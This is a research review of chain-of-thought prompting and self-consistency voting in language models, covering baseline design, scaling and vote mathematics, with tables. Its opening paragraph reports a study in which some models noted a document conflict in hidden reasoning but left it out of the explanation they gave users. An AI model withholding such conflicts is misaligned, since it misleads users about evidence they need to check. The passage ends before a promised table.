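When the evidence is inconclusive, the model should tell the user about the conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent models do this by giving them documents that contradicted facts they reliably got right. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of replies mentioned the conflict. Replies that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the explanation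 they gave the user. Many chat services hide that reasoning, so their users would have no sign that the document needed checking.

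## Chain-of-thought prompting from 2022 to 2026

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model no outside text, so its benefit depends on how well the model reasons in writing. Wei and colleagues introduced the method in January 2022 and concluded that it raised accuracy only in models with about 100 billion parameters and lowered it in most models with fewer than 10 billion. By 2025, other researchers were reporting that it helped older and smaller models most. Part of this change is real, because small models now reason far better than in 2022. The rest comes from the baseline, because many models now write out their reasoning even when experimenters ask only for the answer.

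### The 100-billion-parameter threshold

Wei and colleagues showed each model eight solved arithmetic problems before the question. The chain-of-thought examples included written working, while the baseline examples gave only the answers. The table shows the results for Google's PaLM on GSM8K. The gains and shares of errors removed are calculated from the accuracies.

| Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
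|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | none |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 20.3 | 22% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 | 48% |

The largest model gained the most on both measures. In LaMDA, another Google family, the three models with up to 8 billion parameters each lost about 2 points, while the 137-billion-parameter model gained 7.8.

The threshold was approximate even in 2022, since PaLM already gained 20 points at 62 billion parameters. It also depended on the task. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained nothing on GSM8K, but its accuracy at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible rose from 55.1% to 75.2%.

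Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought. To see which errors a larger model corrected, they read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20, the model had misunderstood the problem, and in 18 it had left out a step. The largest PaLM solved many of these problems. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest converted the length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8.

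Small models were also poor at arithmetic, and some of their replies never reached an answer, which may explain some of the largest drops in accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, chain-of-thought prompting cut the smallest LaMDA model's accuracy from 46.4% to 24.9%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably failed to answer many questions.

Two further tests showed that the gain came from the written steps. When the examples contained rows of dots instead of reasoning steps, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K, and when the steps came after the answer, it scored 6.1%. Both scores are close to the 6.5% baseline and well below the 14.3% the model reached with normal chains of thought. A baseline in which the model writes such steps before answering therefore already includes much of the benefit that the comparison is supposed to measure.

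### Models that reason unasked

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes chain-of-thought prompting as limited to sufficiently large models, but adds that the required size is shrinking as developers train models to reason in steps. Results from 2024 already varied by task. In *Let's Argue Both Sides* (2024), Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy tested Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On a test of whether arguments are logically valid, both sizes scored 53.2% without chain-of-thought prompting. With it, the smaller model scored 59.2% and the larger 71.6%. On general yes-or-no questions, however, the smaller model gained 8.3 points from 65.9%, while the larger gained only 1.9 from 72.8%. On the same questions, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by 6 points and that of the 7-billion-parameter version by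 8.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke and colleagues, 2025) argued that chain-of-thought prompting was becoming less valuable. According to the summary in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 report found that the prompt helped models that do not reason by default, especially older or smaller ones, and made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models.

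An experiment on three models of almost the same size suggests that unprompted reasoning matters more than size here. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the models GSM8K problems alone, with the phrase "Let's think step by step", or with worked examples. The last column shows the best result from four ways of presenting eight examples and reading the answers.

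| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Gain (points) | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral, 7 billion | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 79.8% |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, and Qwen2.5 already tended to work through problems step by step, so the phrase added little. Llama sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it gave a wrong answer, reached the right one in its working and then abandoned it. Worked examples helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating someone else's style distracts a model that already reasons well.

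These gains show how much an instruction to reason adds to a model's usual reply. Mathstral's usual reply already includes reasoning, so the gains don't isolate the effect of reasoning itself.

### Requested and forced answers

To measure the effect of reasoning, experimenters need a baseline in which the model answers without it. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the baseline. They compared two ways of getting a direct answer and illustrated them with a question that amounts to "What number do you multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3?" The correct answer is 3/2. The table shows how a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model replied.

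| Condition | Prompt | Reply | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested baseline | Give only the final answer, without working | Explains the rule for dividing by a fraction, then gives 3/2 | 84 tokens | Right |
| Forced baseline | The same request, with the start of the answer already written and at most 16 more tokens allowed | 10 × 3/2 | 12 tokens | Wrong |
| Chain of thought | Think step by step | Works through the problem, then gives 3/2 | 218 tokens | Right |

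Chain-of-thought prompting did no better on this question than the baseline in which the model was told not to reason, because the model ignored that instruction and reasoned anyway. When the model was forced to answer without reasoning, it got the question wrong, but with chain-of-thought prompting it answered correctly.

Ariel and colleagues repeated this comparison with 29 open-weight Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models of up to 35 billion parameters. They switched off any built-in reasoning mode. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that the results would not depend on one wording.

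In the requested baseline, an average of 43% of answers on each mathematics set and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard were longer than 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Another language model checked a sample of the answers for reasoning, and its labels agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. It found reasoning in 44% to 68% of the long answers, depending on the question set, and in no more than 1% of the short ones.

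*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in other models. This also matters for retrieval tests that run models with reasoning switched off. With its reasoning mode off, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics problems. Across the models tested, an instruction to answer without any reasoning reduced the share of replies with written reasoning from 99.7% to 62.0% on these problems, and from 5.2% to 0.1% on yes-or-no questions.

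The form of a question affects how often a model reasons in its replies, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and tested all the versions on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The model reasoned in 37% of its replies when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it had to choose from a list and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. Model size had no consistent effect. On humanities questions from MMLU, Qwen3 models with 4, 32 and 235 billion parameters reasoned in 57%, 4% and 50% of replies, respectively.

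The requested baseline also depends on the exact wording of the request. Ariel and colleagues tried six versions on GSM8K. When they left out any instruction about showing working, every model answered at length. When they told the models not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Average accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across the six versions.

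### How the baseline changes the ranking

The choice of baseline made a large difference for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, which Ariel and colleagues tested with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. When asked for a direct answer, the model answered at length 79% of the time. The table shows its accuracy on a sample of 100 questions from each set.

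| Question set | Requested baseline | Forced baseline | Chain of thought | Gain over requested (points) | Gain over forced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 16.2 |

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate model in the study on both mathematics sets. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought prompting eliminated about three-quarters of its errors in the requested baseline and 93% of those in the forced one, so its small gain in accuracy over the requested baseline could mislead readers into thinking that strong models no longer benefit from reasoning. On GSM8K, the share of errors removed still differed widely between the two baselines, at about 27% and 62%.

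Since some models reason without being asked much more than others, the choice of baseline also changes which models appear to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of every pair of the 29 models. Switching from one baseline to the other reversed which model gained more in 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the prompt template reversed between 4% and 8%. Even among the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

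The claim by Meincke and colleagues rests on requested baselines and free replies. It is a reasonable guide to whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt, but much weaker evidence that reasoning helps stronger models less, because those baselines can already include reasoning.

Wei and colleagues did not limit the length of replies either, but their baseline was probably less affected because their examples showed answers without working. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before a GSM8K question, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

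### Testing the effect of size

Ariel and colleagues tested the effect of size directly by comparing models from the same developer and generation. They found eight series of such models and checked whether the gain from chain-of-thought prompting rose with the number of parameters.

| Question set | Series in which larger models gained more, requested baseline | Series in which larger models gained more, forced baseline |
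|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On MATH-500, the advantage of larger models nearly disappeared under the forced baseline, possibly because the smaller models in some series wrote out their working more often when asked for a direct answer, which reduced their gains over the requested baseline. On BIG-Bench Hard, the forced baseline made the advantage of larger models more consistent.

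Eight series are too few to settle the matter. If size had no effect and the series were independent, at least seven of the eight would favour larger models about 4% of the time, and all eight would about 0.4% of the time. The result on BIG-Bench Hard is therefore the strongest evidence for an effect of size. Most of the series appear to have only two sizes, and none includes a model with more than 35 billion parameters. In the Qwen3.6 series, the 35-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is debatable whether it is larger than the 27-billion-parameter model.

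Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three of the eight series, whichever question set and baseline the researchers used. This mostly contradicts the older claim that such prompting harms small models.

The choice of baseline had a clearer effect on the relationship between gain and capability. On MATH-500, a model that scored 10 points higher in the forced baseline tended to gain about 11 points more from chain-of-thought prompting. The corresponding figure for the requested baseline was 0.3 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were about 8 points for the forced baseline and 3 for the requested one. More capable models therefore benefited more from reasoning, and the requested baseline hid much of this. The models were released over several years and differ greatly in training, so this pattern is not evidence about the effect of size.

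Ariel and colleagues also tested six larger models. Three belong to the Mistral 3 release. Mistral 3 models almost never gave long replies on GSM8K in the requested baseline, so both baselines give nearly the same gains for them on that benchmark. The table uses the forced baseline and accepts correct answers in the wrong format. The shares of errors removed are calculated from the accuracies.

| Parameters | GSM8K: forced | GSM8K: chain of thought | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed | MATH-500: forced | MATH-500: chain of thought | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
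|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 billion | 24.3% | 94.4% | 70.1 | 93% | 22.1% | 81.5% | 59.4 | 76% |
| 13.9 billion | 29.4% | 95.1% | 65.7 | 93% | 26.7% | 83.8% | 57.1 | 78% |
| 675 billion | 56.2% | 96.8% | 40.6 | 93% | 43.9% | 90.4% | 46.5 | 83% |

The smallest model now gains the most in percentage points, whereas in 2022 PaLM's results showed the reverse. All three models solve nearly every GSM8K problem when they reason, so the gain mainly reflects how many they miss without reasoning. The share of errors removed is the same at every size on GSM8K and rises with size on the harder MATH-500 problems. These are only three models, and the largest uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token. Still, the threshold has moved far, at least for school mathematics. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM solved 4.1% of GSM8K problems at 8 billion parameters, while the Mistral model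 of about the same size solved 94.4%.

### Correcting for long answers

Published studies often report only one baseline, so Ariel and colleagues looked for a way to estimate one gain from the other. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, *F* its accuracy in the forced baseline and *w* the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Accuracy in the requested baseline is then *w* × *C* + (1 − *w*) × *F*. Subtracting this from *C* gives

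gain over the requested baseline = (1 − *w*) × (*C* − *F*).

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, *w* was 79% and the gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points. The formula gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction is easy to apply because counting long answers doesn't require an answer key.

Across the 29 models, the correction worked best on MATH-500. Ranking the models by their gains over the forced baseline instead of the requested baseline changed the order of 84 of the 406 model pairs, and the correction reduced this to 24. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when correct answers in the wrong format were accepted, because many short requested answers left out the required answer box.

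The correction fails when long answers contain no reasoning. On HotpotQA, 37% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, but only about a fifth of these included any reasoning, partly because the answers are often long names. The correction left 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without it.

The formula also fails when starting the model's reply changes its answer for some other reason. The 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 almost never gave long answers on GSM8K, so the formula predicts equal accuracy in the two baselines, but the model scored 40.2% when asked for a direct answer and 51.2% when the researchers started the answer for it. Lei and colleagues saw other side effects, such as models giving one answer and then revising it. The forced baseline removes written reasoning more reliably than a request does, but it does not perfectly isolate the effect of reasoning.

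### Reasoning over supplied passages

Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy much less when the questions came with text to read. Ariel and colleagues gave the 29 models 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with ten Wikipedia passages. They allowed up to 64 tokens in the forced baseline to leave room for long names. The median accuracy was 55.9% in the forced baseline and 58.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. The median of the models' individual gains was 0.7 points, compared with 59.0 on GSM8K. Against the requested baseline, the median gain on HotpotQA was 1.6 points.

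This is likely because these questions depend more on finding the right facts in the passages than on long calculations. The six larger models gained between 1.3 and 8.4 points over the forced baseline, with no clear pattern by size. Switching the baseline reversed which model gained more in 12 of the 15 pairs, but only one pair's gains differed by more than 2 points under both baselines. Gains this small are a poor basis for ranking the models by how much they benefit from reasoning.

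### Flagship models that always reason

Researchers can no longer obtain either baseline properly for some of the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models reject requests to switch reasoning off. They also reject requests that supply the start of the reply, which rules out the forced baseline. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above. A tight length limit does not help, because reasoning counts towards it and can use it up before the model writes an answer.

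Other developers have also removed the option to turn reasoning off in some models. The lowest reasoning setting in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation is "low", and Google Cloud states that users cannot turn reasoning off in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI still offers a "none" setting for GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 among the models that accept requests without reasoning.

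Researchers can still compare low and high reasoning effort on the flagship models, but they cannot turn reasoning off. They therefore cannot test whether these models gain more from reasoning than smaller models that can still run without it. If "think step by step" barely improves a flagship model's score, this may be because the model was already reasoning, as the result for Qwen4-Max suggests.

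## Self-consistency on models from 20 to 540 billion parameters

Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Its effect is easier to measure than that of reasoning, because users can no longer turn reasoning off in some flagship models, but they can still compare self-consistency with a single chain of thought from the same model. Wang and colleagues introduced the method in March 2022 and reported that larger models gained more from it. Their results support this on GSM8K, but on most of their other tasks a smaller model gained more percentage points. The mathematics of voting explains much of this pattern.

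### Forty chains and a vote

Wang and colleagues reused the worked examples of Wei and colleagues, with eight in each arithmetic prompt. They sampled 40 chains per question, took the number after "The answer is" from each, and broke ties in favour of the answer that appeared first. They ran the procedure ten times and averaged the results.

In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. When LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, generated a single chain, it multiplied the price by the seven eggs she had used and answered $14. Three of its five sampled chains ended in $18 and the other two in $26 and $14, so the majority vote gave the right answer.

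The baseline was a single chain from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. Greedy decoding often works better than sampling one chain at random. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one random sample. Voting over 40 samples raised its score to 26.9%, which is 3.3 points above greedy decoding and 7.2 points above one random sample.

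The votes also have to come from varied chains. When the worked examples contained only equations, voting raised LaMDA's GSM8K score by 1.5 points, from 5.0% to 6.5%, compared with 10.6 points for ordinary chains. Wang and colleagues suggest that equations are too short to vary much. Voting over greedy answers from 40 shuffled versions of the prompt's examples raised LaMDA's score by only 2.1 points.

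Without voting, a model sometimes does better answering directly than reasoning through a single chain. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 85.8% answering directly, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with voting. Voting gained 7.4 points over one chain but only 2.6 over a direct answer.

### When voting finds the right answer

Suppose that a question has only two possible answers and that each sampled chain is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Five votes return the right answer if at least three of them are right, which happens with probability

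10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Chance that one chain is right | Chance that five votes are right | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.317 | −8.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | +8.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | +9.1 |

Voting makes a model more likely to return the answer it already samples most often. At a single-sample accuracy of 0.4, that answer is wrong, so voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this drop for two small models on most hard science questions. Voting adds nearly the same number of percentage points at 0.6 and 0.9, but it eliminates 21% of the errors at 0.6 and 91% at 0.9.

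When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if the wrong votes are split. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question correctly in 8 of 20 samples. If the 12 wrong samples all give the same answer, a vote among nine samples drawn from the 20 returns the right answer 20.5% of the time. If the 12 wrong answers are all different, the figure is 97.8%. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, explain that voting works because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers but very few right ones.

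Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%.

As the number of samples grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore settles on the most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong. Bay and Yearick prove that accuracy on a set of questions approaches the share on which the most likely answer is correct. The accuracy of a single random sample is the average probability of a correct answer, so

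gain from many votes = share of questions whose most likely answer is correct − average probability of a correct answer.

Three hypothetical models show how the gain from self-consistency can rise and then fall as models improve. On questions where its most likely answer is wrong, each model has a 10% chance of answering correctly.

| Model | Questions whose most likely answer is correct | Chance of a correct answer on those questions | One sample | Many votes | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
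|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 25% | 60% | 22.5% | 25% | 2.5 | 3% |
| Middling | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 20 | 33% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 86% | 95% | 9 | 64% |

The weak model gains little because a wrong answer usually wins the vote. The strong model makes few errors, so it gains less than the middling model even though voting removes a larger share of its errors.

Bay and Yearick found a similar contrast between two sizes of Llama 3 on GSM8K, using a public collection of 10,000 samples per problem. Voting raised accuracy from 77% to 87% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93% to 97% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model gained more points, but voting removed a larger share of the larger model's errors, about 57% compared with about 43%.

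### UL2, LaMDA and PaLM on ten tasks

The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results for three Google models. It lists the accuracy of one greedy chain, then the accuracy of a vote among 40 sampled chains. The last three columns are calculated from these scores. The first five tasks are arithmetic word problems. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions such as the one about the pear, and the two ARC sets come from school science exams.

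| Task | UL2, 20 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | Errors removed: UL2 | LaMDA | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.1 → 7.3 | 17.1 → 27.7 | 56.5 → 74.4 | 3% | 13% | 41% |
| MultiArith | 10.7 → 15.0 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 5% | 50% | 87% |
| SVAMP | 12.6 → 19.4 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 79.0 → 86.6 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| ASDiv | 16.9 → 21.5 | 49.0 → 58.2 | 74.0 → 81.9 | 6% | 18% | 30% |
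| AddSub | 18.2 → 24.8 | 52.9 → 63.5 | 91.9 → 93.7 | 8% | 23% | 22% |
| AQuA | 23.6 → 26.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| CommonsenseQA | 51.4 → 55.7 | 57.9 → 63.1 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| StrategyQA | 53.3 → 54.9 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 3% | 7% | 26% |
| ARC easy | 61.6 → 69.8 | 75.3 → 79.3 | 95.3 → 96.4 | 21% | 16% | 23% |
| ARC challenge | 42.9 → 49.5 | 55.1 → 59.8 | 85.2 → 88.7 | 12% | 10% | 24% |

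PaLM had the highest accuracy on every task, with and without voting, but it gained the most points from voting on only three: GSM8K, AQuA and StrategyQA. LaMDA gained the most on five tasks, and UL2, the smallest model, gained the most on both ARC sets. On ARC challenge, the gain shrank from 6.6 points to 4.7 and then 3.5 as the models got larger.

The gains on MultiArith were 4.3, 23.9 and 4.6 points, which closely resembles the pattern in the invented example. UL2 could solve few of these problems, so few of its sampled answers were correct and voting could help little. PaLM got only 5.3% of them wrong with a single chain, so it could gain at most 5.3 points.

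Voting removed a larger share of PaLM's errors than of the other models' on eight of the ten tasks. On AddSub, the shares for PaLM and LaMDA were nearly equal. CommonsenseQA is a clearer exception, since voting removed only 8% of PaLM's errors but 12% of LaMDA's. PaLM may have repeated the same wrong answer across samples for most of the questions it missed, in which case more samples would not have helped.

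The three models differ in more than size. UL2, unlike the other two, has separate parts for processing the question and generating the answer. The developers also trained the models on different text, and Wang and colleagues sampled PaLM's answers with more randomness than those of UL2 and LaMDA.

Even between models of the same size, the more capable one does not always gain more from self-consistency. The later of the two GPT-3 versions gained more on GSM8K, but the earlier one gained more on MultiArith, rising from 59.5% to 82.7% while the later one rose from 96.2% to 100%. The earlier version's gain of 23.2 points was almost the same as that of LaMDA, which had started from a similar accuracy.

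The gain from voting can also depend on the prompt. With eight worked examples, voting raised PaLM's GSM8K score by 17.9 points. With only an instruction to reason step by step, voting raised the score by 26.2 points, from 43.0% with a single chain to 69.2%. Although this gain was larger, the scores before and after voting were both lower than with the examples.

Wang and colleagues also tried voting across models of different sizes, using one greedy answer from each. LaMDA and PaLM together scored 36.9% on GSM8K, far below PaLM's 56.5% alone. The combined score is almost exactly the average of their separate scores, as expected with two voters, since neither has a majority when they disagree.

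### Sizes within one family

Wang and colleagues also compared LaMDA models with 2 to 137 billion parameters on GSM8K. Voting helped at every size, but it helped smaller models less. The researchers attribute this to skills, such as arithmetic, that appear only once a model is large enough.

Lewkowycz and colleagues made a fuller comparison using Minerva, a family of models that Google built by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text. They tested the models on competition mathematics (MATH), university science problems (OCWCourses), GSM8K, and the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. The baseline was again a single chain of thought produced by greedy decoding.

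| Task | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Errors removed: 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 14.1 → 25.4 | 27.6 → 43.4 | 33.6 → 50.3 | 13% | 22% | 25% |
| OCWCourses | 7.7 → 12.5 | 12.9 → 23.5 | 17.6 → 30.8 | 5% | 12% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 16.2 → 28.4 | 52.4 → 68.5 | 58.8 → 78.5 | 15% | 34% | 48% |
| Science questions in MMLU | 35.6 → 43.4 | 53.9 → 63.5 | 63.9 → 75.0 | 12% | 21% | 31% |

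On all four tests, both the gain in points and the share of errors removed rose with size. The largest model gained the most even though it used fewer votes on two of the tests, 64 instead of 256 on MATH and 40 instead of 100 on GSM8K. It also received much less of the additional training, 26 billion tokens compared with 164 billion for the smallest model, so size was not the only difference between the models. Still, this is the strongest evidence from 2022 that larger models gain more from voting. No Minerva model scored above 64% with a single chain, so even the largest had many errors left to correct.

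Newer models start from much higher scores on GSM8K, and the pattern in percentage-point gains often reverses for them. *Not All Votes Count!* (2024) reports results for a single reasoning chain and for a vote among 16 chains, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | One chain | 16 votes | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 32.2% | 48.9% | 16.6 | 25% |
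| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 71.6% | 13.9 | 33% |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 88.3% | 91.7% | 3.4 | 29% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 67.6% | 72.9% | 5.3 | 16% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 89.7% | 91.1% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 50.7% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 81.9% | 87.9% | 6.0 | 33% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 29.8% | 39.0% | 9.2 | 13% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 41.2% | 54.4% | 13.2 | 22% |

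In three of the four families, the smallest model gained the most points. The exception is Llama 2, the oldest family, whose larger model solved fewer than half of the problems with one chain. In the three newer families, the share of errors removed changed much less with size, and in no consistent direction.

These results fit the older ones after accounting for starting accuracy. With a single chain, the smallest Qwen2 model solved nearly twice as many GSM8K problems as LaMDA, which has more than 270 times as many parameters. In 2022, larger models produced more correct answers that a vote could select. By 2024, small models could solve many of these problems, and extra size mainly left fewer errors for voting to correct.

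### Predicting the gain from general capability

Size is an uneven guide to the gain, so a measure of capability might predict it better. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tested this on 77 public models from 21 families, none of them instruction-tuned. They combined the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming into three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. They left out GSM8K because they wanted to predict performance on it.

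They then expressed each model's capability as the amount of training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This puts different families on one scale, so a small model with good training data can rank above a larger one. For GSM8K they fitted the curve

ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)) = *a* × log₁₀ *C* − *b*,

where *Y* is accuracy and *C* is the equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The slope *a* shows how quickly accuracy improves with capability. They fitted one curve to answers without reasoning, one to single chains of thought and one to votes among five chains.

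The table gives the fitted values and the accuracies they imply at three levels of capability: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, and a level equivalent to ten times the training compute of Llama 2 70B.

| Method | *a* | *b* | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 1.09 | 4.77 | 6.5% | 17.0% | 37.9% |
| One chain of thought | 2.04 | 5.53 | 16.7% | 60.7% | 92.2% |
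| Five votes | 2.19 | 5.74 | 17.9% | 66.0% | 94.6% |

A tenfold increase in equivalent compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3 without chain-of-thought reasoning, 7.7 with one chain and 8.9 with a vote over five chains. Reasoning therefore nearly doubles the slope of log-odds against log compute, while voting adds little more. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grows much more steeply with capability than the benefit of voting does.

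The curves also imply that the gain from voting rises from about 1 point to 5 and then falls to about 2, as in the invented example. The share of errors that voting removes keeps growing, from about 1% to 14% and then 30%.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used them to predict the results of the other 30. The predictions were accurate for all three methods, and better than predictions from model size or actual training compute. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and compared the forecasts with the results of models released over the following months. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though somewhat off for answers without reasoning.

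The comparison probably understates how much voting can help, because Ruan and colleagues used only five samples, while Wang and colleagues used 40. It also covers only one arithmetic test, and the relative slopes could differ on a task where reasoning helps less, such as answering questions from supplied passages.

### How quickly the vote settles

The number of votes a model needs depends on how far its favourite answer is ahead of the next. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, worked out this relationship. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the model's most likely answer and *p*₂ that of the second most likely. They define the margin as

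*m* = (√*p*₁ − √*p*₂)².

If the most likely answer to a question is correct, the chance that *x* votes return a wrong one falls exponentially with *x*. It is at most about e^(−*mx*), apart from a correction that shrinks as *x* grows. If the most likely answer is wrong, the chance of returning the right one falls in the same way.

The number of votes required depends heavily on the margin. If the right answer has a probability of 50% and the runner-up 20%, the margin is about 0.068, and 40 votes lower the approximate limit on the error to 7%. If the probabilities are 40% and 35%, the margin is only about 0.0017, and reaching the same limit takes roughly 1,600 votes.

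A set of questions contains some with large margins and some that are close, so its average error falls more slowly than the error on a typical question. The first few votes settle the questions with large margins, and later votes mainly reduce the error on the close ones. Feng and colleagues show that, for a broad class of question sets, the part of the error that voting can eliminate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*x*, where *x* is the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues obtained most of their gain from the first 5 or 10 samples.

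The 1/√*x* rule follows from how often close questions occur. A question's margin is the square of the gap between √*p*₁ and √*p*₂. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, squaring them puts many margins very close to zero, and the questions with those margins need the most votes. The error would fall faster in a set with fewer close questions.

To test the theory, Feng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three models: a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, and the general 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They treated these answers as each model's true distribution and simulated votes by drawing from them. The margin predicted how fast the error fell on individual questions, with correlations between 0.86 and 1.00.

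Most questions need few votes, so giving every question the same number wastes samples. Feng and colleagues' method, Blend-ASC, samples one answer at a time, each time for the question whose leading answer looks least secure based on the vote counts of its top two answers. It starts with a rule that works well with few samples and gradually shifts to one that is provably efficient with many.

The next table shows the average number of samples per question that Blend-ASC needed to match ordinary voting with 64 samples. The test included only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct.

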